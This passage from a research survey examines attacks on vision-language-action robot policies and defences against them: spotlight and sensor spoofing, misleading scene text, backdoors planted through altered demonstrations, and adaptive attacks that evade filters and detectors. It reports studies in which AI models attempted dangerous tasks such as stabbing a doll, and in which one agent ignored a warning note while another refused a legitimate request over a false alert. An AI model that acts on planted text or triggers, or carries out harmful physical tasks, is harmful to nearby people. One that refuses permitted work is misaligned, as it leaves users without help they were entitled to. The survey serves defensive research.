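For image labels, *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoids the second round of masking. It arranges the masks so that exactly *k* of them hide the patch, wherever it is. If the masked images produce different labels, the defence looks for one that appears exactly *k* times. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square. On ImageNet with 2% patches, the reported certified accuracy is 75.5%, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. It is less clear what stops an attacker from making a wrong label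 appear exactly *k* times too. The method also counts identical answers, so a version for robots would need a rule for when two continuous actions are the same.

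## Light, sensor signals, written text and hidden triggers

The defences described so far mostly assume that an attacker adds a pattern to one part of an otherwise normal image. Several kinds of attack don't fit that assumption. A coloured lamp changes most of the image at once. A written sign can mislead a robot that reads it correctly. A backdoor makes the policy misbehave when an ordinary object comes into view, and a blurred image can hide what would have led the robot to refuse a dangerous command.

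### Coloured light

Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, attacked VLAs with a single spotlight. The attacker sets the lamp's height, beam width, brightness and colour, then leaves it unchanged during the rollouts. This requires no knowledge of the policy's parameters, only the ability to run the policy in a simulator. An optimizer tried 300 settings and scored each rollout by

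*L* = *D* + 2*E* + 5*F*,

where *D* is the average distance between the gripper's normal and disturbed positions, *E* is that distance at the end of the rollout, and *F* is 1 if the task failed and 0 otherwise. Dropping any one term still gave a success rate of zero, but the arm strayed less far at its worst. With all three, it strayed up to 115.5 cm from its normal path.

The main target in simulation was SmolVLA, a small open policy. Watanabe and colleagues trained one version normally and another with data augmentation that randomly changed the hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness of the training images. The table gives success rates on three LIBERO suites, including rates for a test in which the policy received only greyscale images.

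| Suite | Training | Normal light | Random spotlight | Optimized spotlight | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Ordinary | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Spatial | Augmented | 79.4% | 77.4% | 78.8% | 80.1% |
| Object | Ordinary | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Object | Augmented | 89.8% | 91.6% | 93.2% | 90.5% |
| Long | Ordinary | 58.4% | 22.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Long | Augmented | 50.2% | 49.2% | 47.2% | 47.8% |

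Random spotlights caused most of the drop in performance, so the policy's main weakness was unfamiliar lighting rather than one carefully chosen setting. OpenVLA's success rate on Spatial also fell, from 84.0% to 1.6%, under an optimized spotlight.

Augmentation appeared to solve the problem, but the greyscale column suggests that it did so by teaching the policy to ignore colour. The augmented policy did equally well without any colour. Its training had rotated hues by up to 180 degrees, which can turn a red ball blue while the instruction and the demonstrated movement stay the same, so colour was no longer a reliable guide to the right action. LIBERO does not reveal this loss of colour information because its tasks rarely require a robot to tell identical shapes apart by colour.

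Watanabe and colleagues therefore tested the policies on a real arm. One task was to put a red ball in a bin, with 40 trials per condition. The other was to pick a red or blue ball, as instructed, with 80 trials. They also tested ChromaGuard, their version of the augmentation, which leaves hue unchanged and alters the other properties.

| Policy | Training | One ball, normal light | One ball, spotlight | Choice of colour, normal light | Choice of colour, spotlight |
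|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | Ordinary | 67.5% | 0.0% | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| SmolVLA | Augmented | 77.5% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| SmolVLA | ChromaGuard | 85.0% | 67.5% | 95.0% | 88.8% |
| π0.5 | Ordinary | 77.5% | 25.0% | 47.5% | 18.8% |
| π0.5 | Augmented | 77.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% | 47.5% |
| π0.5 | ChromaGuard | 80.0% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 55.0% |

Under normal light, the augmented SmolVLA completed 39 of the 80 colour-choice trials and grasped the wrong ball in 37, about what guessing would give. With ChromaGuard, the robot never grasped the wrong colour under normal light and did so only twice under the spotlight. ChromaGuard also did best on a harder choice between red and pink, scoring 82.5% under normal light and 72.5% under attack.

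ChromaGuard protected π0.5 against the lamp but did not teach it to tell the colours apart. With ChromaGuard and normal light, π0.5 chose correctly in 41 trials and grasped the wrong ball in the other 39. It had made similar mistakes after ordinary training, which Watanabe and colleagues attribute to its pretraining.

ChromaGuard retrains the part of the policy that produces actions, so it is not a perception defence in the sense used here. SmolVLA's visual encoder stayed frozen, so the later layers must have learned to ignore the colour information it supplied. Embedding matching could have a similar problem if its training images had random hues. A ball that looks blue would have to produce the embedding of a red ball in one image and of a blue ball in another.

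Watanabe and colleagues did not test any of the patch defences against the spotlight. A filter that masks one suspicious region is poorly suited to this attack because the light falls on the objects the robot needs to see. A filter that corrects colours might help, but the ordinary SmolVLA failed every one-ball trial under the spotlight even though the cameras automatically adjusted exposure and white balance. The tests covered only fixed lamps, not lights that flicker or respond to the robot.

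### False signals to the sensors

Other attacks interfere with the sensor itself. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied physical attacks of this kind on VLAs. According to Watanabe and colleagues, the attacker knows nothing about the policy's parameters or training data, and the proposed defence is adversarial training, which exposes the policy to attacks while it learns. The colour results suggest also testing this defence on tasks that depend on the information the attack disturbs, because a policy that has learned to ignore that information will look robust on other tasks.

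*SoK* (2026), a survey of security and privacy in robots built on foundation models, describes two attacks that leave the scene unchanged. In one, sound disturbs a camera's stabilizing hardware, which distorts the images that reach an object detector. The other targets LiDAR, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. An attacker can send false signals from a distance to hide objects from a self-driving car, even at realistic high speeds. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, Li and colleagues list navigation failure and loss of awareness of the surroundings among the dangers of such attacks. OpenVLA and most other manipulation policies discussed here use cameras, so LiDAR spoofing matters mainly for vehicles and mobile robots.

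Comparing data from different sensors can help when the attacker controls only one of them. If a pedestrian disappears from the LiDAR data but remains visible to the camera, the robot has a reason to slow down. But if the robot reacts only to obstacles that both sensors detect, the attacker can hide an obstacle by fooling one sensor. If it stops for anything that either sensor detects, the attacker can halt it with a false object.

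The joint checks described earlier provide some evidence for manipulation robots. ViSTR-GP detected false joint readings. VPC reacted to a rotated camera, so it might also react if sound shifted the image, but masking image squares would not correct that shift either.

### Text that the robot reads correctly

Many robot systems now use general vision-language models, which can read text in the scene. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu and colleagues distinguish between corrupting what a sensor records and placing text where a robot will see it. With placed text, the camera may record the words accurately and the model may read them correctly. The mistake is to treat the words as a command when they did not come from the robot's user. Cleaning the image doesn't correct this mistake, because the image is already accurate.

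UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes research in which such text changed the decisions of robotic systems without any intrusion into their software. The attack is called CHAI, short for command hijacking against embodied AI.

Huang Yanfen (2026) reported for the news site iThome on a public demonstration at CyberSec 2026, a security conference in Taiwan. Researchers at VicOne, which sells security for cars and robots, had trained a robot dog's VLA to respond to two pictures. The dog took up a fighting pose when it saw a boxer and made a heart shape with its front legs when it saw a smiling woman. The researchers then placed a conference flyer over the woman's picture. The flyer included large bold words about combat posture, readiness and detecting hostility, and the dog threw a punch instead of making a heart.

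The demonstration shows that a printed sheet can change a real robot's action, but it is weaker evidence that the words caused the change. The flyer lay in front of the picture that should have produced the heart, and Huang mentions no trial with a blank flyer. VicOne also trained the dog itself, so the result does not show how often commercial robots would fail this way.

*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) reports first-hand on two trials with a small robot arm and a planning agent that used GPT-4o. In one, a user asked the arm to put a toy rabbit in a box, unaware of a handwritten note that read "The paint is not dry, do not touch!" The agent ignored the note and moved the rabbit. In the other, a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around", and the agent raised a false safety alert and refused a legitimate request.

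A filter that erased all writing would prevent the false alert but also remove the warning about the paint. The researchers instead built a defence that judges whether the text is relevant to the task. It alerted the user to the wet paint, ignored the artwork and completed the second task. These two illustrated cases give little evidence of how often the method works. Relevance is also an incomplete test, because an attacker could put a false wet-paint notice on a dry toy. The robot would then need other evidence to tell whether the notice was genuine.

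The defences against patches have the same difficulty with useful text. CertVLA's proof treats a small sign like any other patch. If a warning sign makes the policy stop, masking the sign changes the action, so CertVLA rejects the stop. It can then accept the action predicted with the sign hidden, and the robot would carry on. BYOVLA could also remove a useful sign if GPT-4o listed it as irrelevant. VPC should not react to a sign unless the sign disturbs how the encoder represents the arm. None of these defences has a published test against misleading text.

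### Hidden triggers in industrial arms

An attacker plants a backdoor before the robot is in use, by altering part of the training data so that the policy behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. The trigger can be an everyday object, so filters that search for unusual pixels may miss it.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, planted backdoors in policies for two commercial arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6. They altered only five demonstrations, a tenth of the training set. In each, they placed a common workshop object away from the task as the trigger and changed the recorded movement so that the arm dropped the item while lifting it. Across two tasks and both arms, the policies succeeded in 8 to 10 of 10 rollouts without the trigger and dropped the item in 8 to 10 of 10 with it. Opening the gripper is a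 normal movement, so a safety filter could miss the attack.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to remove the trigger from the image while the robot was running. Their defence uses clean demonstrations to mark the objects that the task needs. It then checks the rest of the workspace for areas where the policy's attention looks suspicious, and cleans those pixels before the policy receives the image. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the policy at three levels, using more clean data and training at each level. They tested on the sorting task with the trigger present.

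| Defence | Rollouts in which the backdoor activated | Successful rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 2% | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Fine-tuning, 4% | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Fine-tuning, 8% | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Online input cleaning | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Five rollouts per method are too few to estimate how reliable the cleaning is. One activation in five rollouts is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 70%. If two defences worked equally well, a gap as large as one activation against four would occur by chance about one time in five. The difference in successful rollouts, five against none, is much harder to attribute to chance.

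With input cleaning, the backdoor activated once, yet all five rollouts succeeded. The robot may have dropped the screw and picked it up again, or the figures in the two columns may come from separate rollouts.

The cleaning doesn't change the policy's parameters, but it requires access to the policy's attention. It also assumes that the trigger lies in the background. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could put the trigger on the arm or on the object the robot has to handle, where the defence deliberately leaves the pixels unchanged. The defence also doesn't cover backdoors activated by a phrase in the instruction.

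### Detecting and removing a backdoor

*TMT* (2026) describes a detector that looks for a trigger's effect inside the policy rather than for the trigger in the image. The detector learns from normal rollouts what the vectors entering the backbone usually look like and how they change from layer to layer. It raises an alarm when either departs too far from normal. The policy stays frozen, but the detector needs access to the policy's internal vectors.

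The main test used OpenVLA-OFT with three backdoors. The detector learned from three tasks in LIBERO's Long suite, and the test used the remaining tasks.

| Backdoor | Trigger | Effect | Triggered rollouts detected | Normal rollouts with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | White patch | The task fails | 100% | 0.6% |
| GoBA | Physical box | The robot pursues the attacker's goal | 83.4% | 8.6% |
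| DropVLA | The word "carefully" and a red dot | The gripper opens | 73.6% | 0.0% |

GoBA produces movements that each look normal, such as approaching an object and opening the gripper, but they serve the wrong goal. This makes the attack hard to distinguish from an unfamiliar task. None of the ten other detectors in the comparison found more than 43% of GoBA rollouts, and the one that reached 43% also raised false alarms on 43% of normal rollouts. STRIP, an older method from image classification, had an AUROC of 0.94 but detected only 4% of GoBA rollouts at its chosen threshold.

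On a real arm running π0.5, TMT detected every GoBA rollout on two new tasks without a false alarm. A simpler novelty detector that used only the robot's own state did equally well, so this trial supports runtime detection in general more than it supports reading the policy's internal vectors.

*TMT* also reports a preliminary way to remove the backdoor. A frozen copy of the compromised policy receives the scene without the trigger and outputs the normal action. A second copy learns to produce that action whether or not the trigger is present. Under the three attacks, success rates rose from at most 0.4% to between 92.2% and 95.5%, while clean performance changed by at most 2.2 points.

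This method requires images that contain the trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot create the matching pairs, although a detector might help find examples. Zhang and colleagues tried ordinary fine-tuning without such pairs. Training on clean scenes doesn't directly train a policy to change its response to the trigger, which may explain why the backdoor survived.

### When the robot cannot see the danger

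Poor images can also lead a robot to do something harmful that it would otherwise refuse. *On the Vulnerability of LLM/VLM-Controlled Robotics* (2024) already described simple attacks that use blur, noise, colour filters, shifted images and added white rectangles. More recently, researchers have tested what happens when such changes hide a danger.

*Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* (Antipov, November 2026), published on the Russian site SecurityLab, describes the RoboSpoof study by Robocurve, a start-up that evaluates AI models on robots and that Y Combinator lists as founded in 2026. Five general AI models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, took turns controlling a real two-armed robot with three cameras. The models received five dangerous instructions, all of which they should have refused, such as stabbing an object that was in fact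 a baby doll, pouring water into a toaster and mixing bleach with ammonia.

Each model worked with clear images, blurred images and deliberately altered ones. The real objects stayed where they were, but the altered images showed an apple in place of the doll, a saucepan in place of the toaster, and the labels of ordinary drinks on bottles of chemicals.

| Camera images | Trials with an attempt at the dangerous task |
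|---|---|
| Clear | 81 of 300 (27%) |
| Blurred | 263 of 300 (88%) |
| Altered | 291 of 300 (97%) |

The blurred and altered conditions test different weaknesses. When every camera shows an apple instead of a doll, the images give the model no reason to refuse, so the 97% figure mostly shows that the deception worked. With blurred images, the model could in principle detect that it lacks information and stop. Gemini attempted the task in 45% of blurred trials, while the other four models did so in 97% to 100%.

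These percentages measure attempts, not injuries or accidents. The containers were empty and the electrical socket had no power. A separate AI model judged the robot's behaviour, with no additional check of where the objects ended up. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the images from the effect of controlling a robot, since even clear images led to 81 attempts. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) addresses that second effect by comparing refusals in text, in simulation and on a real robot. It concludes that a model's refusal in conversation does not reliably carry over to controlling a robot.

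A robot can also misread its surroundings when nobody interferes with its camera. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always responded safely to written descriptions, but they often failed to understand the scene when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so this figure does not estimate how often this would happen in a home.

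The Robocurve researchers call for safeguards that stop a robot when it has too little information, even if the user tells it to continue. A sharpness check could stop the robot when the image is blurred, but it would not detect a clear picture of the wrong object. Detecting that would require a separate camera or another source that the attacker had not altered. A restoration network might recover some detail from a blurred image, but it might also put a sharp, harmless-looking object where the doll should be, removing the blur that gave the robot a reason to stop.

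### Which defences cover which attacks

The table sorts the defences into five kinds. Region removal includes filters such as PAD and RECLAIM, and checks include VPC, backdoor detectors and comparisons between sensors. Policy retraining is included for comparison, although it is not a perception defence.

"Tested" means researchers have tried at least one defence of that kind on a robot or in simulation, whether or not it worked well. "Plausible" means the design could address the attack but has no known test against it. "Outside" means the design does not address the attack. The last two labels are judgements based on how the defences work.

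| Attack | Retrained encoder | Region removal or image repair | Checks and detectors | Masking with a certificate | Policy retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Textured object | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Tested | Plausible |
| Coloured light | Plausible | Plausible, by colour correction | Plausible | Outside | Tested |
| False sensor signals | Plausible, for cameras | Outside | Tested, for joint readings | Outside | Tested |
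| Misleading text | Outside | Tested, in two demonstrations | Outside | Plausible, for small signs | Plausible |
| Hidden visual trigger | Plausible | Tested, in five rollouts | Tested | Plausible, for small triggers | Tested |
| Blur that hides a danger | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Outside | Plausible |
| Altered camera images | Outside | Outside | Plausible, with a separate camera | Outside | Outside |

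## How the defences fare when the attacker knows them

A defence can do well in a test and still fail against someone who has studied it. In most of the robot experiments described so far, researchers computed a patch for the undefended policy, added the defence and ran the robot again with the same patch. This tests the defence only against an attacker who doesn't know it is there. An attacker who knew about the defence would compute the patch for the defended robot, which researchers call an adaptive attack.

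### Why a fixed patch measures too little

Suppose a filter *g* cleans each image before the policy receives it. The attack objective *J* then depends on the filtered image *g*(*v*′) instead of the patched image *v*′. The original patch *δ*\* maximizes the average of *J*(*v*′), but for *J*(*g*(*v*′)) it is only one candidate among many. The best patch against the defended robot therefore scores at least as high:

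max over *δ* of 𝔼[*J*(*g*(*v*′))] ≥ 𝔼[*J*(*g*(*v*′))] at *δ* = *δ*\*.

If *J* measures how often the robot fails, the robot's success rate under the most effective new patch can be no higher than its success rate under the old one.

Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS), for example, darkens areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. An attacker who knows this can add a penalty for steep gradients to the attack's objective and search for a smoother pattern. At the filter's usual setting, a pixel with a scaled gradient of 0.1 keeps 77% of its brightness, or all of it if the average gradient over its block is low enough. The smoother pattern may be weaker than the original against an undefended robot, but that doesn't matter to an attacker whose target uses LGS.

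### Getting a gradient through a defence

Most attacks find a harmful pattern by following the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel affects the attacker's objective. Some defences make the gradient useless without removing the harmful patterns, a problem known as gradient masking. Suppose a filter rounds brightness values to the nearest multiple of 10. Values of 12 and 14 both become 10, so a small change from 12 has no effect and the gradient is zero. A larger change, to 16, would get through as 20, but an attack that follows the gradient stops at 12. Testing the defence with only this kind of attack makes it look stronger than it is.

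Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets around this. The attacker runs the real filter to see what the policy does, but replaces it with a similar smooth function when calculating the gradient. For rounding, the simplest replacement is a function that returns its input unchanged. The attacker can then calculate that the pixel should become brighter, and after a few steps its value passes 15 and the output jumps to 20. BPDA works well only if the replacement resembles the filter.

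Defences that add random noise present the attacker with a different problem, because the best change for one random draw may do nothing for the next. The attacker can calculate the gradient for several draws and follow the average, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Patch designers use the same method to make a pattern work from many viewing angles.

### Defences that failed under better attacks

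Athalye, Carlini and Wagner applied these methods in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six completely and the seventh partially. They also listed warning signs that an evaluation is unreliable, such as an attack with less information doing better than one with more, or an attack failing even when there is no limit on how much it can change the image.

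Researchers then began to include adaptive attacks in their own papers, but these were often weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented 13 more defences whose developers had tried to evaluate them adaptively. They concluded that no standard attack is enough, because each defence must be tested with an attack designed around its own weak point. Carlini and Wagner had similarly bypassed ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017).

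In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020), Chiang, Ni and colleagues also broke two early patch filters, including LGS, with attacks that took the filters into account. They then developed a certificate. Certificates avoid this problem because their proofs cover adaptive attacks within the stated limits.

More recent filters have done little better. Yang and colleagues used their 3D scans of objects to compare several of them with REIN-EAD, the defence that moves the camera. The table shows how often attacks made the classifier fail. The ordinary attacks had full access to the classifier but ignored the defence, while the adaptive attack used BPDA to target the classifier and the defence together.

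| Defence | Three ordinary attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7–100% | 100% |
| JPEG compression | 92.4–99.5% | 100% |
| LGS | 18.4–64.6% | 93.5% |
| PAD | 25.3–29.5% | 90.5% |
| PatchZero | 5.3–7.5% | 80.7% |
| DIFFender | 20.6–61.4% | 45.1% |
| REIN-EAD | 3.2–4.3% | 29.0% |

PatchZero performed almost as well as REIN-EAD until the attacker took PatchZero into account. PAD's result matters for robots because, in the *RECLAIM* experiments, PAD raised OpenVLA's success rate from zero to 41% against a patch that was not designed to evade it. A patch designed to evade PAD might undo most of that gain.

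Against DIFFender, the diffusion-based filter, the adaptive attack succeeded 45.1% of the time and the best ordinary attack 61.4%. This is one of the warning signs, because an attacker who knows about DIFFender can still use the ordinary attack. The true success rate for an informed attacker is therefore at least 61.4%. The adaptive attack probably did worse because it approximated DIFFender's gradient poorly.

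### JPEG and diffusion filters on web agents

The best measured comparison outside robotics comes from *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, which tested an online shopping agent. The agent had to choose a requested product from a page of five. The attacker could alter the photograph of one wrong product, changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range. With no attack and no filter, the agent chose correctly 93% of the time.

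The adaptive attacker started from a photograph that already fooled the unfiltered agent and improved it through the filter over 60 steps. It used BPDA for JPEG and averaged over two draws at each step for random filters. The table gives the agent's accuracy on 60 attacked pages.

| Filter | Attacker ignores the filter | Attacker knows the filter |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
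| Random noise | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion, one noise level for the whole page | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Diffusion, more noise where the model looks most | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The same, with more noise elsewhere too | 89.2% | 80.8% |

When the attacker accounted for JPEG compression, the number of pages with a correct choice fell from 24 to 5. The diffusion filters kept more of their protection, but their figures are upper limits on how well they protect. They are hard to attack because the optimizer has to compute gradients through the denoising network while the noise changes at every step, so a better attack may exist.

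JPEG compression may fail even against an attacker who hasn't planned for it. Wang and colleagues, who designed patches from the first frames of a rollout, tried simple filters on OpenVLA. With the patch present, the robot completed 19.0% of rollouts without a filter, 20.8% with JPEG compression and 19.8% with a blur. They had not optimized the patch against either filter.

### One attack on a family of filters

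Diffusion filters are hard to attack directly because they are slow and need a lot of memory. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that an attacker can use a simpler filter as a stand-in. They computed faint changes to 500 photographs using a diffusion filter with only three denoising steps, then tested the altered photographs on eight other filters. The attacker received no feedback from those filters, but the classifier behind them was always the same.

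The table shows how often the classifier failed with five of the filters. The ordinary attack ignored the filters. The other two attacks used the same stand-in and averaged over random draws. BPDA treated the stand-in as if it returned its input unchanged, while the full attack computed the gradient through all three denoising steps.

| Filter in front of the classifier | Ordinary attack | BPDA | Full gradient |
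|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging blur | 31.4% | 77.6% | 94.2% |
| JPEG compression, quality 20 | 19.4% | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure (diffusion) | 6.0% | 15.8% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff (diffusion) | 5.0% | 15.8% | 58.0% |
| SSNI (diffusion) | 6.2% | 64.0% | 91.2% |

Across all eight filters, the full attack succeeded in 79% of cases and the ordinary one in 16%. Both figures are slightly too high, because the filters alone caused errors on 2% to 13% of the unaltered photographs.

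BPDA does poorly against DiffPure and ContrastDiff because it assumes that a filter returns an image close to its input. That is roughly true of a blur or JPEG compression, but diffusion filters change the structure of even a clean image, so the gradient BPDA assumes points in the wrong direction. Withstanding BPDA alone is therefore weak evidence that a diffusion filter is robust. The same mismatch could also explain DIFFender's result in the comparison by Yang and colleagues.

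The choice of stand-in also matters. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues used a simple blur to compute the changes, the attack succeeded against DiffPure in only about 8% of cases. Their explanation is that every filter leaves some parts of the image sensitive to small changes, and that these parts overlap between filters. A weak filter leaves so many that an attack may rely on ones a stronger filter would smooth out. A strong stand-in limits the attack to parts that stay sensitive under both filters. If this is right, a robot that switches randomly between several filters may gain little, because the same altered image can get past all of them.

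Hardened visual encoders showed a similar pattern. The researchers tested three of them in the vision-language model LLaVA. Images altered to fool the model with FARE succeeded in 13.8% of cases with FARE itself, 11.6% with SimCLIP, a similarly trained encoder, and 7.0% with TeCoA. Images made on ordinary CLIP succeeded in at most 0.6% of cases with any hardened encoder. Hardening thus stopped attacks made on the unhardened encoder much better than attacks made on another hardened one. This is also a concern for retrained robot encoders, because most tests of them use patches made for the original encoder.

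None of these experiments used a robot or a patch. The attacker altered the whole image by less than 2% per pixel and spent about 2.3 minutes on each photograph. A printed patch attack is harder because one fixed pattern has to work on hundreds of different frames, but the attacker can completely change the pixels the patch covers.

### Attacks on the parts of a camera-moving defence

An attack on a moving camera must account for how the patch affects where the camera goes next. Calculating this exactly for four camera steps takes almost 90 GB of graphics memory, unless the program discards intermediate results and recomputes them later. With recomputation, Yang and colleagues could attack all four steps of EAD, REIN-EAD's predecessor, but not the 16 steps of REIN-EAD.

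They therefore tried three partial attacks in the face recognition test. In the first, they replaced the movement network with random camera movements and looked for patterned glasses that worked for all of them. In the second, they attacked only the perception network, by pushing its internal summary of the scene away from the normal one. In the third, they tried to make the movement network keep the camera still while recognition failed. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

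| Attack | Impersonation, EAD | Impersonation, REIN-EAD | Avoiding recognition, EAD | Avoiding recognition, REIN-EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random camera movements | 8.3% | 4.2% | 22.1% | 8.2% |
| Perception network only | 1.0% | 2.1% | 10.1% | 3.1% |
| Movement network only | 9.4% | 2.2% | 16.8% | 2.1% |
| Whole system | 7.3% | Not possible | 15.8% | Not possible |

Yang and colleagues conclude that REIN-EAD remains robust. The low attack success rates are encouraging, but the attacks were probably not as strong as they could have been. Against EAD, following the true gradient through the whole system worked less well than treating the camera's movements as random. Yang and colleagues suggest that the true gradient may vanish or explode over several steps, which would be a form of gradient masking. The three partial attacks on REIN-EAD impersonated someone at most 4.2% of the time, compared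 with 7.4% for 3DAdv, which ignores the defence and which an informed attacker could also use.

The 29% attack success rate on scanned objects is therefore the more informative of the two. It is about seven times the rate for ordinary attacks, although every other defence in that comparison did worse. Neither experiment involved a robot task.

### A re-optimized patch against SARF

Structure-aware robust fine-tuning (SARF), which retrains the encoder to keep the policy's attention in the right places, has had the most direct adaptive test on robot tasks. Zhang and colleagues re-optimized their attention-based attack, AGSD, against the retrained OpenVLA, using the attack's original objective. The retrained model still completed an average of 71.4% of rollouts across the four LIBERO suites, compared with 75.4% when shown a patch of random noise.

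A loss of 4 points is small for an attack that had reduced the undefended policy to zero. However, AGSD puts the most weight on drawing attention to the patch, which is what SARF's training puts the most weight on preventing. Repeating AGSD therefore attacks SARF where it should be strongest. An attacker who had read the paper would probably try to change the actions while leaving the attention nearly normal, and could start with UADA, which targets the actions directly. Zhang and colleagues tested UADA, UPA and EDPA, but they describe only the AGSD patch as re-optimized.

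The test also placed patches at random. An attacker can choose the position, and Wang and colleagues found on the ten Goal tasks that a patch was more effective where the policy's attention was strongest than at a random position. Zhang and colleagues did not report results for re-optimized patches larger than 5% of the image. If a much larger patch still had little effect, that would suggest the optimizer was failing rather than SARF succeeding. Zhang and colleagues list adaptive attacks by independent researchers as future work.

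The trials on a real arm did not include an adaptive attack. The undefended policy and the versions with embedding matching and SARF were all tested against the same printed patch, so the 65% success rate with SARF applies only to an attacker who had not prepared for SARF.

### Evading the joint check

To defeat a detector, a patch must harm the robot without raising an alarm. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* tested whether one patch can do both against visual-proprioceptive consistency (VPC), a detector that compares where the arm appears to be with its position according to the joint readings. The researchers added a penalty to the UADA attack, with a weight λ that sets how much the attacker values stealth over damage.

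One version penalized changes to the embeddings of the squares that show the real arm. In this test, mentioned earlier, UADA did little more damage than noise once a large λ forced it to leave those embeddings nearly intact.

The other version penalized VPC's own mismatch score *D*, which requires the attacker to know exactly how the detector works. With a small λ, the attack stayed harmful but VPC detected it. With a large λ, the patch was harder to detect but did little more harm than noise. The study found no setting that made the patch both harmful and hard to detect.

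The evidence is narrow, since both versions used only the OpenVLA model and the Spatial suite. The study also shows the results only as curves. A patch designed for the Long suite might have had more room to evade VPC, which at its fixed threshold had detected 91.8% of attacked frames on Long, compared with 99.8% on Spatial.

UADA may also be the wrong attack to adapt, because it works largely by making the patch look like a second arm, which is what VPC detects. Adding the penalty might only slightly weaken a patch that disrupts how the policy handles an object, like the one by Liu, Lin and colleagues.

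The attack on *D* may have been weaker than necessary for two reasons. VPC averages the gradient of *D* over noisy copies of the image when it looks for a patch, but the published attack objective does not. The attack also did not account for what VPC does after an alarm. An attacker could design a patch that raises *D* in a way that leads VPC to mask the bowl instead of the patch. The robot would then fail because of the defence, even though the detector had worked.

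### Defences without an adaptive test

*RECLAIM* reports no test against an attacker who knows the method, but its design suggests several possible attacks. RECLAIM rules out suspicious regions that overlap the robot too much, so an attacker could place the patch where the arm usually passes in front of it. It examines at most five regions at a time, so a few harmless patterns that attract attention might take up those places and leave the harmful pattern unexamined. It also searches for regions with steady attention, so an attacker could penalize attention to the patch and rely on distorted embeddings instead.

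A fair test of RECLAIM would be difficult to build because the defence chooses among up to 45 edited images and rejects edits that fail fixed checks, and neither step has a useful gradient. If a standard gradient attack failed, the cause could be gradient masking rather than robustness. A fair test would need a smooth approximation of the choice, or an attack that runs the defended policy many times and compares the outcomes.

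It is unclear whether Xu and colleagues made new patches for the retrained encoder when they tested embedding matching. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, which used EDPA patches made for the undefended OpenVLA, measured success rates more than twice as high. Optimizing the patches against the retrained encoder could explain Xu and colleagues' lower figures, but so could differences in training or attack strength. If they did re-optimize the patches, their defence faced a harder test than some of its rivals.

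No published work tests BYOVLA against patches of any kind. It removes only what GPT-4o lists as irrelevant, so an attacker might just need to print the pattern on something the task seems to require, such as the plate.

### How much a physical attacker can know

Adaptive tests usually give the attacker full access to the policy and the defence. Someone who wants to disrupt a warehouse robot rarely has that access. They can't read the robot's parameters or run its software thousands of times, and they may get only one chance to place a patch. Wang and colleagues make part of this argument against earlier attacks, saying it is unrealistic for an attacker to have a recording of the entire rollout.

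Printing the patch also makes an adaptive attack harder. A patch that stays just below a detector's threshold in simulation may exceed it when the colours change or the camera sees it from another angle. An adaptive attack that is already weak in digital form could well become harmless when printed. The physical tests of SARF and VPC do not show how large this effect is, because neither used an adaptive patch.

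However, the attacker can prepare without access to the robot. Anyone can download the public models that many companies start from, add a published defence and practise in simulation. In the VPC study, the undefended OpenVLA succeeded at most 10% of the time on each of the other three suites when attacked with patches optimized only on the Spatial suite. Filters such as LGS and PAD require no secret information about the policy. An attacker could also retrain a public encoder by a published method and use it as a stand-in, much as Wang, Zheng and colleagues did with filters and encoders.

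The attacker doesn't have to know the defence's exact settings either. In a test on photographs containing text, *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* applied JPEG compression at quality 20. Accuracy was 70.6% against altered images prepared for qualities between 60 and 95. When the attacker also had images prepared for qualities between 10 and 95, a range that includes the defence's setting, accuracy fell to 58.5%.

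Secrecy gives better protection when the robot's policy differs a lot from any public one, just as patches made on OpenVLA had little effect on π0. VPC also uses the camera's position and statistics from the robot's training images, which an outsider would have to estimate. But if a company installs the same defence on thousands of robots, a single stolen or resold robot could reveal those details.

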